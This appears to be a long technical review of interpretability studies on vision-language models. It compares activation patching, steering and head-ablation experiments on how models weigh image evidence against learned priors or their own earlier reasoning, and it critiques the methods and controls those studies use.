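| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 27.0 | 42.4 |

The paper's abstract describes thinking models as nearly three times more vulnerable. That holds for the two larger Qwen3-VL models in the table, but the ratio is below two for the other three. One thinking model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 21.8 points, barely more than the 19.3 the original model lost.

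Accuracy fell steadily as Shi's group kept more of the earlier reasoning before the swap, from the first 25% to 50% to 75%. The exact wording of the added sentence mattered much less. Across ten versions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 36.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Accuracy was similar, at 35.3%, when they swapped the picture at a point where the model had written such a remark by itself, so the failure was not due to the inserted sentence as such.

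This experiment changes the input rather than copying internal states. In Shi and colleagues' procedure, the model continues from the new picture, the question and its old reasoning. Both the visual tokens and the question's tokens can supply information about the new picture, and only the written reasoning still describes the old one. The model therefore failed because its own reasoning outweighed the image information available through either the direct or the text-mediated route, not because it chose one route over the other.

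Like paired patching, the swap puts two sources in conflict, so it can't show how much the image contributes when it agrees with the reasoning. But conflict is the right condition for testing whether a second look at the image works as a check. A second look is meant to correct reasoning that doesn't match the picture, so it has little value if it can't change the answer when the two conflict. Real errors may be easier to correct than the mismatches the swap creates, because here the whole chain of reasoning consistently describes another picture.

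The models could use the new picture when a user asked them in a separate message to check the image again. Accuracy after the swap rose from 34.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and from 36.6% to 67.5% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scored 76.0% in normal use. A separate message changes the source of the request and also makes the model begin a new reply instead of continuing its old reasoning. But the recovery shows that the old reasoning hadn't made the new picture inaccessible.

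Shi's group looked for an explanation in the attention weights. In one layer of the 235-billion-parameter thinking model, average attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own remark. Attention weights alone don't show what a model uses, so the researchers also doubled the weights on the visual tokens in all layers while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking continued its reasoning. This raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. So weak attention to the image accounts for part of the failure, but doubling the weights raised accuracy less than the user's request did.

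## Images that contradict what the model knows

Shi's group used a new picture that conflicted with reasoning the model had already written, whereas a conflict image contradicts what the model learned in training. If a VLM has to name the colour of a banana that someone has recoloured blue, the picture supports "blue" and memory supports "yellow", the answer researchers call the model's prior. Researchers know both answers in advance, so the logit difference between them shows which one the model favours.

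Conflict images, such as a picture of an object in an unusual colour, test whether a model answers from the image or from what it learned in training. They don't test perception itself, so a wrong answer is evidence about which source the model favours only if the model detected the unusual colour.

### Does the model register what is odd?

Most of this research uses Visual CounterFact, a set of images that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). They collected pictures of 575 objects with a typical colour and shifted each object's hue to an unlikely colour, keeping its texture and shading. A second part reverses sizes, so that a fly is larger than a strawberry. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?"

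| Model | "This", odd colour (% correct) | "Most", odd colour (% correct) | "Most", normal colour (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 37.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7 | 47.5 | 87.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 82.6 | 43.3 | 84.5 |

The models could usually name an unusual colour shown in the picture, and they could usually recall an object's normal colour when the picture showed it. They failed mainly when asked for the normal colour of an object pictured in a different one.

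Models also make the opposite mistake, answering "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested whether models fail to detect the colour in those cases by training probes on the internal states of seven models. The probes already detected the altered colour well a tenth of the way through the network (an AUC of at least 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their confidence scores were almost the same whether the model went on to give the colour in the picture or the remembered one. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have relied on features that merely accompany the odd colour.

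A test on other images supports the same conclusion. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw a picture from the visual tokens in a model's last layer. They then used it on pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. Annotators counted the abnormal number in 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures, although the three models tested had answered almost every question about these animals incorrectly. Visual tokens in the last layer can no longer affect the answer, but the information in them must have passed through the visual tokens of earlier layers, where the rest of the network could have used it.

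### Changing which source wins

Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried to control the choice from inside the model, using a steering vector rather than patching states from one run into another. Like the verdict direction on SSU-Bench, the vector is an average difference between final-token states. They subtracted the state under the "most" question from the state under the "this" question and averaged the result over the recoloured pictures.

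Adding this vector to the final token over a few neighbouring layers changed 90 to 94% of the remembered colours to the colour in the picture. Subtracting it changed only 46 to 57% of answers from the pictured colour to the remembered one. Adding the vector worked best in layers between about half and three quarters of the way through each network.

The average covers objects with many different odd colours, so it can't contain the right colour for each picture. It presumably shifts the model towards using the image, and later computation then supplies "blue" or "orange". This intervention therefore differs from copying a final-token state that already contains the answer.

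Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for the attention heads involved in this conflict. They used 500 pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, each with a sentence to complete ("The wolf is howling at the"). From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-12B completed this sentence with "moon". They kept only the items where, without the picture, the model ranked the remembered word above the word that matched the picture. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT ranked the remembered word higher in only 27% of cases.

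They used the logit lens to rank the heads by which of the two words their outputs favoured, and selected the top 20 on each side. The heads that favoured the picture's word gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the heads that favoured the remembered word. The researchers then changed the final token's attention weights in both groups at once:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}}$$

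The first change applies to the picture heads and the second to the memory heads. LLaVA-NeXT favoured the remembered word in up to 74% of cases when $\lambda$ was positive and in as few as 16% when it was negative. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect.

Ortu and colleagues got a similar result by zeroing the visual tokens that received the most attention from the picture's heads. Zeroing 10 to 30% of the tokens restored many of the remembered answers, and the share eventually levelled off at around 80%. Zeroing the same number of random tokens had little effect. The evidence for "sun" is therefore in a limited part of the picture, which these heads attend to. Like the token replacement by Neo's group, this experiment doesn't show which route the information takes.

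### Swapping the image or the instruction

Researchers can build a pair from a conflict image by changing either the image or the instruction. Nooralahzadeh's group kept the question ("What color is the banana?") and swapped a blue banana for a yellow one. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the blue banana and changed the instruction, asking what colour the object is either "here" or "usually". Both papers used the colour images from Visual CounterFact, but they reached opposite conclusions about where to patch.

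| | *Arbitration Failure* | *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image | The instruction |
| Models patched | Nine, from 7 to 72 billion parameters | Five, from 3 to 10 billion parameters |
| Examples | 100 per model, including some the model got wrong | 73 to 212 per model, all answered correctly under both instructions |
| Patching the final token | Leaves 90 to 98% of answers unchanged | Transfers the choice in the second half of the network |
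| Patching other positions | All positions together flip 60 to 84% of answers | Not tested |

Nooralahzadeh's group conclude that final-token patching, a standard method for language models, fails in VLMs because visual information is spread over many tokens. They recommend patching the whole sequence instead. Lietzow's group, however, patched only the final token and found both the layers and the individual heads that control the choice.

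### What whole-sequence patching shows

The whole-sequence patch replaces the state at every position in one layer with the states from the yellow banana's run, and the question is the same in both runs. Later layers therefore have no information specific to the blue banana when they compute the first word of the answer. The model should answer as it would for the yellow banana whichever layer the researcher patches, so a changed answer doesn't show that the chosen layer plays a special part in the decision.

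Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that none of their 900 patches moved an answer from the remembered colour to the odd one. They take this as evidence of a one-way effect, but the copied states always came from a picture with the normal colour, so no other result was likely. They also suggest that some answers did not flip because other layers held redundant information, but a patch that overwrites every position leaves no such information for the first word. More likely, the model's answer was already "yellow", or it used an unexpected colour word for the normal picture.

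Patching only the text tokens flipped at most 2% of answers, while patching only the visual tokens produced most of the full effect. The table shows these results for six of the nine models. Its first column gives the crossover, the average depth at which the logit lens first steadily favours the picture's colour at the final token.

| Model | Crossover (% of depth) | Flips, all tokens (%) | Flips, visual tokens only (%) |
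|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 | 78 | 77 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 84 | 84 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 68 | 67 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 82 | 57 |

Nooralahzadeh's group chose which layer to patch based on the crossover. In the three models for which they show the layer, it lies about nine tenths of the way to the crossover. The two models with the latest crossovers are also the two where the visual tokens alone fall clearly short. The group attribute the shortfall to architecture and note that it disappears in larger models. The depth of the patched layer is another explanation, because the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL have earlier crossovers. The group presumably patched them at an earlier relative depth, before much of the information had left the visual tokens.

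The choice of layer also explains much of the failure at the final token. At the layer the researchers patch, the picture's colour is not yet ahead at that token by their own measure.

### Does the patched layer reconcile the two papers?

Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results: which input they swap and which layer they patch. Swapping the image first changes the visual tokens, while swapping the instruction changes the text and, in most of these models, leaves the visual tokens unchanged. The effect of either swap takes some layers to reach the final token, so patching that token works only at layers after the effect has arrived.

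In an appendix to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues repeated their experiment, swapping the image instead of the instruction and still patching only the final token. For each model, they identified the shortest run of layers that accounts for at least 80% of the rise in recovery. These runs began at 52 to 76% of depth, the same range as for the instruction swap. Final-token patching therefore works in VLMs when the image changes, provided the patch is late enough. The spread of information over many visual tokens is a reason to expect failure only in early layers.

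Comparing individual models gives a more detailed check. The table adds the depth at which Vankadaru and DuTell, using another kind of altered image, found that image evidence moves to the answer position. For the instruction swap, it gives the first depth at which patching the final token flips half of the answers.

| Model | Failed final-token patch, image swap | Image evidence reaches the answer position | Instruction swap, "here" into "usually" | Instruction swap, "usually" into "here" |
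|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38% | 58% | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | near 40% | 57% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (first column), Qwen2.5-VL-7B (others) | 64% | 73% | 64% | 75% |

In both LLaVA models, the failed patch came well before the image evidence reached the answer position, though the depth for LLaVA-NeXT is an estimate from its crossover. Qwen supports the explanation less firmly because the gap is small and the comparison involves two versions of the model.

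The LLaVA-NeXT results also show that depth is only part of the explanation. At about 38% of depth, copying the final token's state from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers, whereas copying it between images at a similar depth flipped almost none. If the colour has not reached the final token by then, the copied state must carry something else, most plausibly the instruction to use the image. Later layers can then fetch the colour from the visual tokens, which are the same in both runs. When the state is copied between images, the visual tokens still hold the original colour, so later layers would fetch that colour instead.

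Both parts of the reconciliation therefore hold. The kind of swap determines which tokens can carry the difference at the start, and the layer determines whether patching the final token can transfer it. Patching the final token at every layer under both swaps, with the same examples and measure, would settle the remaining uncertainty about Qwen.

### The swap also decides which heads matter

Lietzow's group go beyond the claim that the decision forms late, arguing that VLMs use the picture by default and need a small set of attention heads to override it with memory. They swapped the instruction and patched heads one at a time, which identified 8 to 24 "promoting" heads per model (1.6 to 3.8% of all heads). Setting these heads' outputs to zero at the final token flipped 68 to 96% of the answers based on memory but at most 7.5% of those based on the picture.

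The heads appear to affect the answer in two ways. A few late heads wrote the picture's colour directly into the output, and that colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the others changed the answer without writing a colour. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they shifted attention between image and text depending on the instruction, while in PaliGemma the heads attended to the image under both instructions.

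Swapping the instruction is poorly suited to finding the heads that answers about the picture depend on, because a head that passes on "blue" regardless of the instruction has the same state in both runs. Removing the heads that the method does detect could leave answers about the picture intact because the method missed the heads that matter for them.

The image swap allows a direct comparison. The table gives the share of answers that flipped after the researchers removed the promoting heads found with each swap.

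| Model | Instruction-swap heads: remembered answers flipped (%) | Instruction-swap heads: picture answers flipped (%) | Image-swap heads: remembered answers flipped (%) | Image-swap heads: picture answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
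| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

In the Qwen and LLaVA models the asymmetry reverses, and the heads found with an image swap matter more for answers about the picture. Lietzow's group point out that even the largest of these effects, 40.6%, is well below the 68 to 96% for remembered answers, and conclude that answers based on the picture are more robust. That conclusion is fair given the effect sizes, but it is weaker than the claim that there is a default with a separate override.

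Counting flips may also enlarge the asymmetry, because it ignores how strongly a model preferred its original answer. With an oddly coloured picture, the models gave the remembered colour in only 18 to 56% of cases when the question asked for it. The examples that passed the filter could therefore include many in which the models only narrowly preferred the remembered colour. Answers about the picture were correct far more often and may have had wider margins.

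The heads are not specific to colour. On a few dozen absurd scenes with open-ended answers, the method again selected 20 of LLaVA-NeXT's 24 promoting heads and all 12 in the larger PaliGemma. Removing the newly selected heads flipped 38 to 59% of remembered answers and 4 to 14% of answers about the picture. These tests used only 17 to 33 examples per model and again relied on an instruction swap.

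Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing the two swaps, so that each question appears with both the normal and the odd picture. If a head resolves conflicts between the picture and what the model knows, its effect when the two conflict should be larger than the separate effects of instruction and image would predict. If it only responds to the word "usually", its effect should be the same with either picture.

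### Are the same heads at work without a conflict?

*Believing Is Seeing* reports a similar test. Vankadaru and DuTell made a grayscale copy of each conflict image, which weakens the evidence for the picture's answer, and patched the model's states from the copy into its run on the original (noising). They divided each network into eight bands of layers and patched either the image positions or the answer position in one band at a time. They used only the items where the grayscale copy changed the logit difference by at least 0.5.

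This test produced the depths given above at which image evidence reaches the answer position. The researchers then repeated it on items where the model already favoured the picture's answer without seeing it. In all nine models they compared, the evidence moved to the answer position in the same band as before or an adjacent one. Models thus seem to process surprising and unsurprising pictures along much the same path.

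Ortu and colleagues argued that the heads favoring the picture's answer are recruited specifically for conflicts, because suppressing them left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a benchmark that tests which objects are present. Vankadaru and DuTell's results limit that conclusion. They chose 20 heads per model by the same method and replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which lowered the score for the picture's answer by about as much without a conflict as with one. The two results are compatible if the scores for "yes" and "no" are far apart on POPE's questions, since a head can then contribute to the score without changing the answer. In that case, the heads are part of ordinary vision, and a conflict only makes their contribution visible.

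The studies also differ on Gemma-3-12B. Ortu's experiment reweighted attention in both the picture heads and the memory heads, which raised the share of remembered answers from 18% to as much as 83%. Vankadaru and DuTell averaged out the top 20 picture heads, which reversed only 1.8% of the answers that had followed the picture. Ortu's intervention also strengthened the memory heads, and its strength was adjustable, so it could change the answer even if the picture heads weren't necessary for it. In the seven other architectures, averaging out the picture heads reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, usually more than averaging out random heads from the same layers did.

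Making the models answer from the picture was harder than making them answer from memory. Tripling each head's deviation from its average recovered the picture-based answer in 12 to 33% of the cases where the model had answered from memory. On a second set of conflicts, the method worked better than applying it to random heads in only five of nine models. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, by contrast, steering towards the picture succeeded more often than steering away from it, but that experiment started from answers to the "most" question. Its steering vector restored the instruction to look at the picture, which the questions in the other study had never removed.

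On the three LLaVA models, replacing the picture with a plain grey image removed nearly all the answers that had followed the picture, so those answers came from the picture's content rather than from a general bias towards one of the words. When Vankadaru and DuTell took the patched states from a different picture of the same scene instead of a grayscale copy, the depth at which the evidence crossed shifted, so the crossing depths in the table depend on the grayscale edit as well as the model. These depths also don't establish that the evidence took a direct route, because the share that passed through the question's tokens ranged from almost none in Fuyu, a model without a vision encoder, to more than half in Gemma-3.

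The outcome of an individual conflict remains hard to predict. The picture won more often when it was clear and when the prior was weak, and the two influences added up:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{picture wins}) = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, $\pi$ is the strength of the prior without an image, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted for each model. Clarity had a reliable effect in all eleven models and the prior did in ten, but together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation on new items.

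### Following an instruction to trust or ignore the image

The instruction swap works only on examples where the model follows the instruction, and Li and colleagues show that these are rare. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 conflict images about colour, size, weight, number, and place or time. They pair each question with two instructions, "Consider only the image to answer the question" and "Ignore the image to answer the question", and count an example as correct only if the model ranks the right answer higher under both.

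A model that ignored the instruction would score 0 on this measure, and one that chose at random would score 25%. Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families averaged 14.7%. When told to follow the picture, they did so in 45.7% of cases, and when told to rely on memory, they did so in 68.9%. When a sentence stated the odd fact instead of an image showing it, they followed it in 73.9% of cases when told to, and their rate of relying on memory when told to hardly changed. The comparison is uneven because the sentence spells out the answer, but it suggests that the models have more trouble using the picture than ignoring it.

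These averages also show that "vision by default" fits some kinds of conflict better than others, and recoloured objects are among those it fits best. The untuned models leaned towards the picture for colour and size, as in the studies that used Visual CounterFact, but towards memory for number, weight, and place or time. When asked how many legs an animal has, a model tends to give the usual number even though its visual tokens still encode the number shown.

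Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples about place and time raised the average score to 52.7%, with large gains on colour, which the training had not included. The models followed both instructions often enough for patching only after this fine-tuning. Li's group swapped the instruction and copied attention outputs at the final token. In each of the six models, copying the outputs from a continuous band of middle to upper layers was enough to switch the answer between picture and memory. The widest band, in Qwen3.5-4B, covered 12 layers.

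This agrees with Lietzow's group on the position and the approximate depth, in newer models. But the training taught the models to obey exactly this instruction, so it may have strengthened the mechanism or created part of it. To test the original models, the researchers learned a single direction $u$ of length 1 and set the final token's value along it to a constant $c$, leaving the rest of the state alone:

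$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ favours the picture and another favours memory. Without any written instruction, setting $c$ raised the original models' score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while using random directions lowered it to 5.9%. The original models can therefore respond to a signal that selects the source, even though they seldom follow the written instruction. Li and colleagues don't claim that the models used this direction before the researchers learned it.

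## From a located component to a claim about mechanism

Patching studies often claim more about a component than Li and colleagues claimed about their direction. Suppose a researcher copies one attention head's output from a run on a red car into a run on a blue car, and the answer moves from "blue" towards "red". The researcher might draw any of four conclusions about the head, and each needs a further test.

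| Claim about the head | What the patch leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| It carries the car's colour | Whether some other difference between the images moved the answer | Patch between images that differ in other ways but show the same colour |
| The model needs it | Whether other heads could do the same work | Remove the head in ordinary runs and compare with removing other heads |
| It is specific to colour | Whether it also passes on shape, position or any other answer | Repeat the patch and the removal with questions about other properties |
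| It computes a stated variable, "the colour of the car" | Whether it holds the colour or only the word the model is about to produce | Make a swap that should lead to an answer neither run gave |

### Carrying, needing and specialising

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* provides evidence on the first three claims for one set of heads. The researchers asked three small VLMs whether one object was left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. The corrupted image had the two objects swapped. Patching a single head in the language model recovered up to 0.26 of the gap between the runs in InternVL3.5-4B, 0.32 in Ministral3-3B and 1.0, the entire gap, in Gemma3-4B.

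A network can carry information even when recovery from every single head is low. In the vision encoders of Ministral and InternVL, no head recovered more than 0.025, but patching the encoders' full output recovered 0.98 to 1.0. The encoders evidently supply the objects' positions but spread this information over many heads.

To find out which heads the models needed, the researchers replaced head outputs with averages and calculated how much of the logit difference $F$ remained:

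$$\text{faithfulness}(H) = \frac{\overline{F_H} - \overline{F_\emptyset}}{\overline{F_M} - \overline{F_\emptyset}}$$

The bars are averages over examples. $F_H$ is the logit difference when only the heads in $H$ work normally, $F_M$ is the difference for the intact model, and $F_\emptyset$ is the difference when every head's output is an average. The table shows how many heads the researchers had to remove, in order of recovery or in random order, before less than a tenth of the behaviour remained.

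| Model | Heads in the language model | Removed in order of recovery | Removed in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 |

These heads are necessary but far from sufficient. When the researchers kept only the top heads and averaged out the rest, the behaviour disappeared, and restoring more than half of it required at least 71% of all heads to work normally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of test for confirming a circuit: patch everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour remains. By that standard, the study found a bottleneck rather than a circuit. Its statement that 1% of the heads "drive" the prediction is true only in the sense that the prediction fails without them.

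The evidence for specificity is weaker. Six of Ministral's ten highest-ranked heads were the same for all three directions, so they are not specific to left and right. They might handle spatial relations in general. But every prompt also listed two one-word answers, so a head that helps the model choose between listed words would rank highly for all three directions too. Amplifying these heads affected answers to general questions more than amplifying random heads did, which suggests that they have other uses.

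Low accuracy after removing heads can also be misleading evidence that those heads are specialised. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used probes to find heads associated with eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts and mathematical reasoning. They then multiplied the outputs of these heads by 0.001. Removing a function's own heads usually impaired it more than removing another function's heads, although 18% of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. In one example, however, the damaged model replied only "Your answer here", apparently a placeholder from the prompt. If a score counts this reply as a failure to understand text, it can't distinguish the loss of one ability from a general breakdown.

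The results also varied between models. Removing the heads for mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on Clevr-Math, a set of counting problems, from 94% to 0%, but raised InternVL3-2B's from 20% to 29%. Removing the heads for recognising objects and scenes lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on questions about photographs from 54% to 7%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at 55%.

### Testing for a variable

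*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter test of the claim that a component computes a variable. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes a small program that might describe how the network solves the task, and assigns each variable in the program to a place in the network. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with the one it takes on another input, makes the matching replacement in the network, and checks whether the program and the network give the same answer.

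Suppose the question is "Are the car and the bus the same colour?" and the proposed program stores the car's colour and the bus's colour, then compares them. The researcher thinks a certain head holds the car's colour.

| | Car | Bus | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | red | blue | no |
| Other image | blue | green | no |
| Program after taking the car's colour from the other image | blue | blue | yes |

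If copying the head's output from the second run into the first makes the network answer "yes", the head can't simply have carried the second run's answer, because that answer was "no". An ordinary patch between a red and a blue car can't rule this out, because the colour and the answer change together.

The usual score is the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{net}(x_i, M(x'_i)) = \text{prog}(x_i, V(x'_i))\right]$$

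Here $M(x'_i)$ is the component's state on the other input, $V(x'_i)$ is the variable's value on that input, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Many of the swaps should change the program's answer, because swapping a component that does nothing still produces a match whenever the answer should stay the same.

One VLM experiment already had roughly this form. Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the colour of one of three squares. Patching in the final token's state from another run at certain layers made the model name the colour that the original picture had at the position of the other run's answer. This is expected if the patched state held a position, and hard to explain if it held a colour word.

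High agreement is evidence for the program only over alternatives that predict different answers. If the car is always on the left in the test images, a head that holds "the colour of the object on the left" would score as well as one that holds the colour of the car. Low agreement may only mean that the researcher chose too small a component, because the colour may be spread across several heads. A swap can also produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't use on natural inputs, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

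### Which examples remain

Most patching experiments discard part of their data. *Projective Steering* used only image pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images. If a model gives the same answer for both, its answer reflects a bias, and if it gets the clean image wrong, there is no correct behaviour to restore. *V-SEAM* and the SSU-Bench study applied similar filters. The results therefore describe examples that the model handles well and that the intervention changes, and these may not be the examples it usually fails on.

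Gemma3-4B is an extreme case. Its accuracy on front-or-behind questions was about 50%, and its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall for each answer) imply that it gave the same answer almost every time. It would rarely have got both images of a pair right, so very few pairs can have passed the filter. The study still lists five of Gemma's heads as universal, meaning they ranked highly for all three directions. Gemma's most important head for left/right and above/below is not among the five, perhaps only because the front-or-behind ranking was unreliable.

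Filtering can also make two interventions appear to disagree about a model. In an invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, half of them about small objects and half about large ones. Patching one head gives a recovery of 0.6 on every small-object question and 0 on every large-object question, however the researcher alters the image. Noise mostly breaks the answers about small objects, while an image editor succeeds mostly with large ones.

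| | Small objects | Large objects | Total | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 350 | 350 | 700 | |
| Answer also changes under noise | 240 | 60 | 300 | 0.48 |
| Answer also changes after the edit | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.15 |

The head seems to be three times as important under noise, although its effect on any one question is the same. At most 160 questions can be in both subsets. Comparing the interventions only on those shared questions, or reporting small and large objects separately, would remove the false disagreement. Reporting only that both experiments "used correctly answered examples" would hide that the disagreement is false.

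### The value that replaces a state

A researcher without a second image can still overwrite an internal state, but has to choose a replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an average over the dataset slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for a network.

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) aimed to make VLMs faster by skipping some of the computation at the visual tokens. To find out in which layers they could skip it, they overwrote the outputs of the attention and MLP projections (the learned matrices inside these blocks) at those tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. They compared four replacements: an average from 100 examples, zeros, random noise, and the stored output of a randomly drawn visual token.

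On questions about spatial relations, objects and science, the average preserved accuracy most consistently in the early layers. Zeros and noise did more immediate damage, especially on the science questions. Outputs from random visual tokens were competitive in some layers but less stable, because the result depended on which token the researchers drew.

The result with averages suggests that later layers need a typical contribution from the early layers, but not one computed for the particular token. Someone who tried only zeros might instead conclude that the early layers do essential processing of the image. Neither result means that the model could do without the visual tokens, since each token's original vector remained in the residual stream throughout.

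Jiang and colleagues found much larger differences between replacements in the same model. They scaled the selected heads down to almost nothing, replaced the heads' outputs with those from a question that required a different function, or replaced them with the average over such questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct after each intervention, for six of the eight functions.

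| Function of the selected heads | Scaled to near zero | Average from another function | Random example from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 57.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Extracting information from text | 63.0 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 37.2 | 17.1 |
| Inference | 0.0 | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Recognising colour, shape and other simple features | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Recalling visual knowledge | 75.8 | 66.7 | 62.1 |

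All three methods lowered accuracy, so the paper describes them as consistent, but the ranking of the functions depends on the method. With scaling, the heads for mathematics seem far more important than those for recalling facts, while with averages the order reverses.

The replacements from another function remove information and also insert states that belong to a different kind of question. For extracting information from text, accuracy was 63.0% after scaling down the selected heads and 59.3% after scaling down as many random heads, so that test gives no evidence that the selected heads matter more than random ones. Accuracy was about 35% after the other replacements, but the comparison of replacement methods did not test them in random heads, where they might have done as much harm.

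A replacement may be harmless in either of two places but do damage when made in both. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for layers to skip, once from the first layer forwards and once from the last layer backwards. They allowed each search to reduce accuracy on 100 validation examples by at most a set share. With the limit at 5%, skipping both groups of layers together reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the full test sets from 87.5% to 52.6% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, and from 77.3% to 18.2% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. The small validation set may account for some of the drop. Another possible reason is that each group can compensate when the other is skipped, as in an OR gate.

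### Blank images as a control

A blank image can serve as a control as well as a corrupted input. If an intervention supposedly acts on visual information, a researcher can check whether it still works when there is nothing to see. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, did this with a direction that represents an object's position. They asked VLMs which quadrant of a picture an object was in, with the options labelled A to D. For each quadrant $q$, they averaged the model's states at the words naming the object to get a vector $C_q$. They then tried to move the answer to another quadrant by changing the state at those words:

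$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}), \qquad \alpha = 5$$

The score is the share of cases in which the target's letter ranked highest of the four, minus the same share when a random vector of equal length was added instead. It was +.156 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and +.168 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When Wang and Xu replaced the picture with a uniform grey canvas, the scores shrank to within about .04 of zero. This control used only 20 examples per quadrant, but the target letter's logit showed the same pattern. With the original pictures, it rose by 1.25 and 0.86 more than with random vectors in the two models, respectively. With the grey canvas, the difference was less than 0.1 in either direction. So the effect was not lost just because the models strongly preferred one letter on blank images.

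The direction therefore does not simply push the model towards a letter regardless of the image. Wang and Xu conclude that it is grounded in the image, but the control does not fully establish where its content comes from. An object description such as "the man on the left" partly states the position, which could have contributed to the averages. If the model uses the position only when it has a picture, even a direction derived from words would stop working on a grey canvas. A researcher could test this by computing the averages from runs on blank images. If the same direction emerged, it could not have come from the picture.

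Other controls support the narrower claim that the effect depends on which direction is added and at which word. Using the direction for the perpendicular axis changed the score by at most .031, and adding the correct direction at an unrelated word changed it by at most .017.

The size of the intervention is a more serious concern, because $\alpha = 5$ makes the change five times as large as the natural difference between quadrants. In separate tests with $\alpha = 1$, the scores were only +.011 in the Qwen model and +.031 in the LLaVA model. The models can respond to an exaggerated position signal, but these results are weak evidence of how much they rely on it at normal strength.

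A change in the scores for the four letters also doesn't guarantee a change in the written answer. When the models wrote up to 128 tokens, steering them towards wrong quadrants lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of the ten. Janus-Pro-7B's accuracy did not change, although that model had shown the largest effect on the letter scores (+.325). Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates text through a separate pathway. A simpler explanation is that they steered at layer 16 in the writing test, whereas the effect on the letters peaked at layer 12. On a second dataset, the effect in Janus was +.315 at layer 12 and +.002 at layer 16.

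### Does a successful repair confirm the explanation?

Many researchers check a located component by changing it and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues call this step reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit alone doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would work better. In the LLaVA edits by Basu's group, for example, editing middle and late layers also helped.

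*Projective Steering* is a good example of current practice. After finding the necessary heads, the researchers computed each head's average output $\mu$ and the direction $v$ that separates its outputs for opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". They then amplified the head's own deviation from the average along that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\langle h - \mu,\, v\rangle\, v, \qquad \alpha = 2.75$$

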